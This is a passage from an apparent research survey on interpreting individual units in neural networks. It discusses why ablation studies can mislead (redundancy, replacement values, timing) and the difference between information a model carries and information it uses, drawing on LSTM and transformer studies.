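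The bottom units look almost useless until the classifier is retrained on them. However, giving every word its most common part of speech already yields 91.6% on this task, so the bottom units may carry little information about grammar beyond what the word itself implies. In an LSTM language model, retraining on the bottom 10% recovered less (62.4%), and Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation networks spread their information more widely.

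### Why removing a unit can mislead

Redundancy makes a unit look less important than it is. The clearest letter unit in the memory network of Bowers and colleagues could disappear without any effect, for example. The problem is worse for distributed codes, as the 16 weaker units from the first explanation illustrate. Together they replace the hand-built quotation unit and keep its input gate shut when a quotation closes. The table shows what happens to that gate if some of them are set to zero:

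| Units still working | Input gate at the closing mark |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00004 |
| 15 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.9997 |

Suppose a network uses 16 units together to track quotations, and removing any one of them makes no practical difference. A researcher who tested them one at a time would call all 16 unimportant, although the network can't track quotations without them. If a single unit carried the whole feature, removing it would stop the network from tracking quotations. Removing units one at a time therefore makes local codes look more important than distributed ones, even when the network depends equally on both.

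Training methods affect redundancy too. Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout can lead a network to store the same information in several units. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the layer they were studying, removing a single unit did much less harm to the worst-hit class. Dropout also sharply reduced the number of interpretable units, whereas it had increased the number of local units in the small networks described under the fourth explanation. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also attributes an image network's resistance to damage partly to redundant units.

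The measured damage also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at zero did less damage than fixing them at their average. Their units had a ReLU, so zero was the "off" state. In an LSTM, zero is in the middle of a unit's range, and the unit may rarely take that value. For example, the sentiment unit's final values on IMDB reviews form two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones.

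The average can be just as unnatural. In a novel where 20% of the text is in quotations, the hand-built unit's output averages 0.15, which corresponds to neither inside nor outside a quotation. A better test replaces the unit's value with one from a different real context, such as using its value from inside a quotation while the network reads ordinary narrative. This shows whether the network uses the unit's signal while keeping the unit within its normal range.

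In a recurrent network, the timing of a unit's removal also affects what the experiment tests. Lakretz and colleagues fixed the number units at zero while the network was processing the sentence, so the effects could build up from word to word. Bau and colleagues erased units after the encoder had finished but before translation began, so their results show which units the rest of the system uses, but not which ones the encoder depends on. Donnelly and Roegiest did neither, and measured only what a classifier could extract.

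No study appears to have removed equal numbers of interpretable and uninterpretable units from the same LSTM language model. Bowers and colleagues removed only selective units, and both groups of channels in the Sokoban network included some labeled channels. A fair comparison would also match the interpretable and uninterpretable units by how active they are and report the damage separately for different contexts.

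### Information that a network carries but does not use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined the difference between information that a model's units carry and information that the model uses. They studied two transformers, mainly a multilingual version of BERT in which each layer outputs 768 numbers, or units, per word. They ranked the units by their relevance to properties such as tense and gender, using two kinds of probe and a difference between averages.

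Setting units to zero was surprisingly ineffective. In most cases they could erase about 400 of the 768 units in an early layer, or 200 to 300 in later ones, without changing the model's output. So they tried shifting units towards a different value of the property:

```
new h_i = h_i + α_i (average with new value − average with old value)
```

The factor α is larger for units that rank higher. For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting the top 50 units changed 49% of the model's predictions, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with a different gender. Zeroing the same 50 units changed only 1%. A researcher who relied on zeroing would have concluded that the model doesn't use these units for gender.

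Information in a unit can be easy to read and still have little effect on the network's predictions. One of the probes was good at finding small sets of units from which a classifier could read a property, but ranking units by the difference between averages usually found units that had more effect on the predictions.

In the main experiments, however, α was 8 for the top unit, which shifted it far beyond its usual values. The size of the shift may explain some of the effect, although shifting randomly chosen units had a much smaller effect.

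Martin removed units and checked which classes the network then handled worse. A unit's selectivity for a class was only weakly related to its importance for that class. A unit was rarely most important for the class it was most selective for, so a researcher who named it after that class would usually choose the wrong one.

His experiments with LSTMs show that a network may not need selective units. He trained LSTMs with 200 units on the list-recall task in which Bowers and colleagues had found letter units. With a vocabulary of 300 words, the networks recalled all the words in 98% of seven-word lists. No unit perfectly separated the words containing a particular letter from the rest, and none passed his cutoff for single words.

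With only 30 words, between 21 and 30 of the 200 units did separate a letter perfectly, depending on the length of the lists. But Martin found about the same number, 24 to 29, in untrained simple recurrent networks with random weights. Each letter appeared in only three of the 30 words, so random weights could easily single out a letter. The untrained networks could not recall any lists, so their selective units were not contributing to any ability.

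### Small groups of neurons in newer language models

A small group of neurons can be enough to trace some computations in a transformer. Yao and colleagues, for example, found such a group for verb agreement in Pythia-1b. But how much a model depends on such a group seems to vary widely, judging by the seven models that Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested.

Both studies concern grammar, where the correct answer depends on a few clear features. They provide less evidence about behaviour such as judging sentiment, for which 100 randomly chosen LSTM units did better than the single unit known as the "sentiment neuron".
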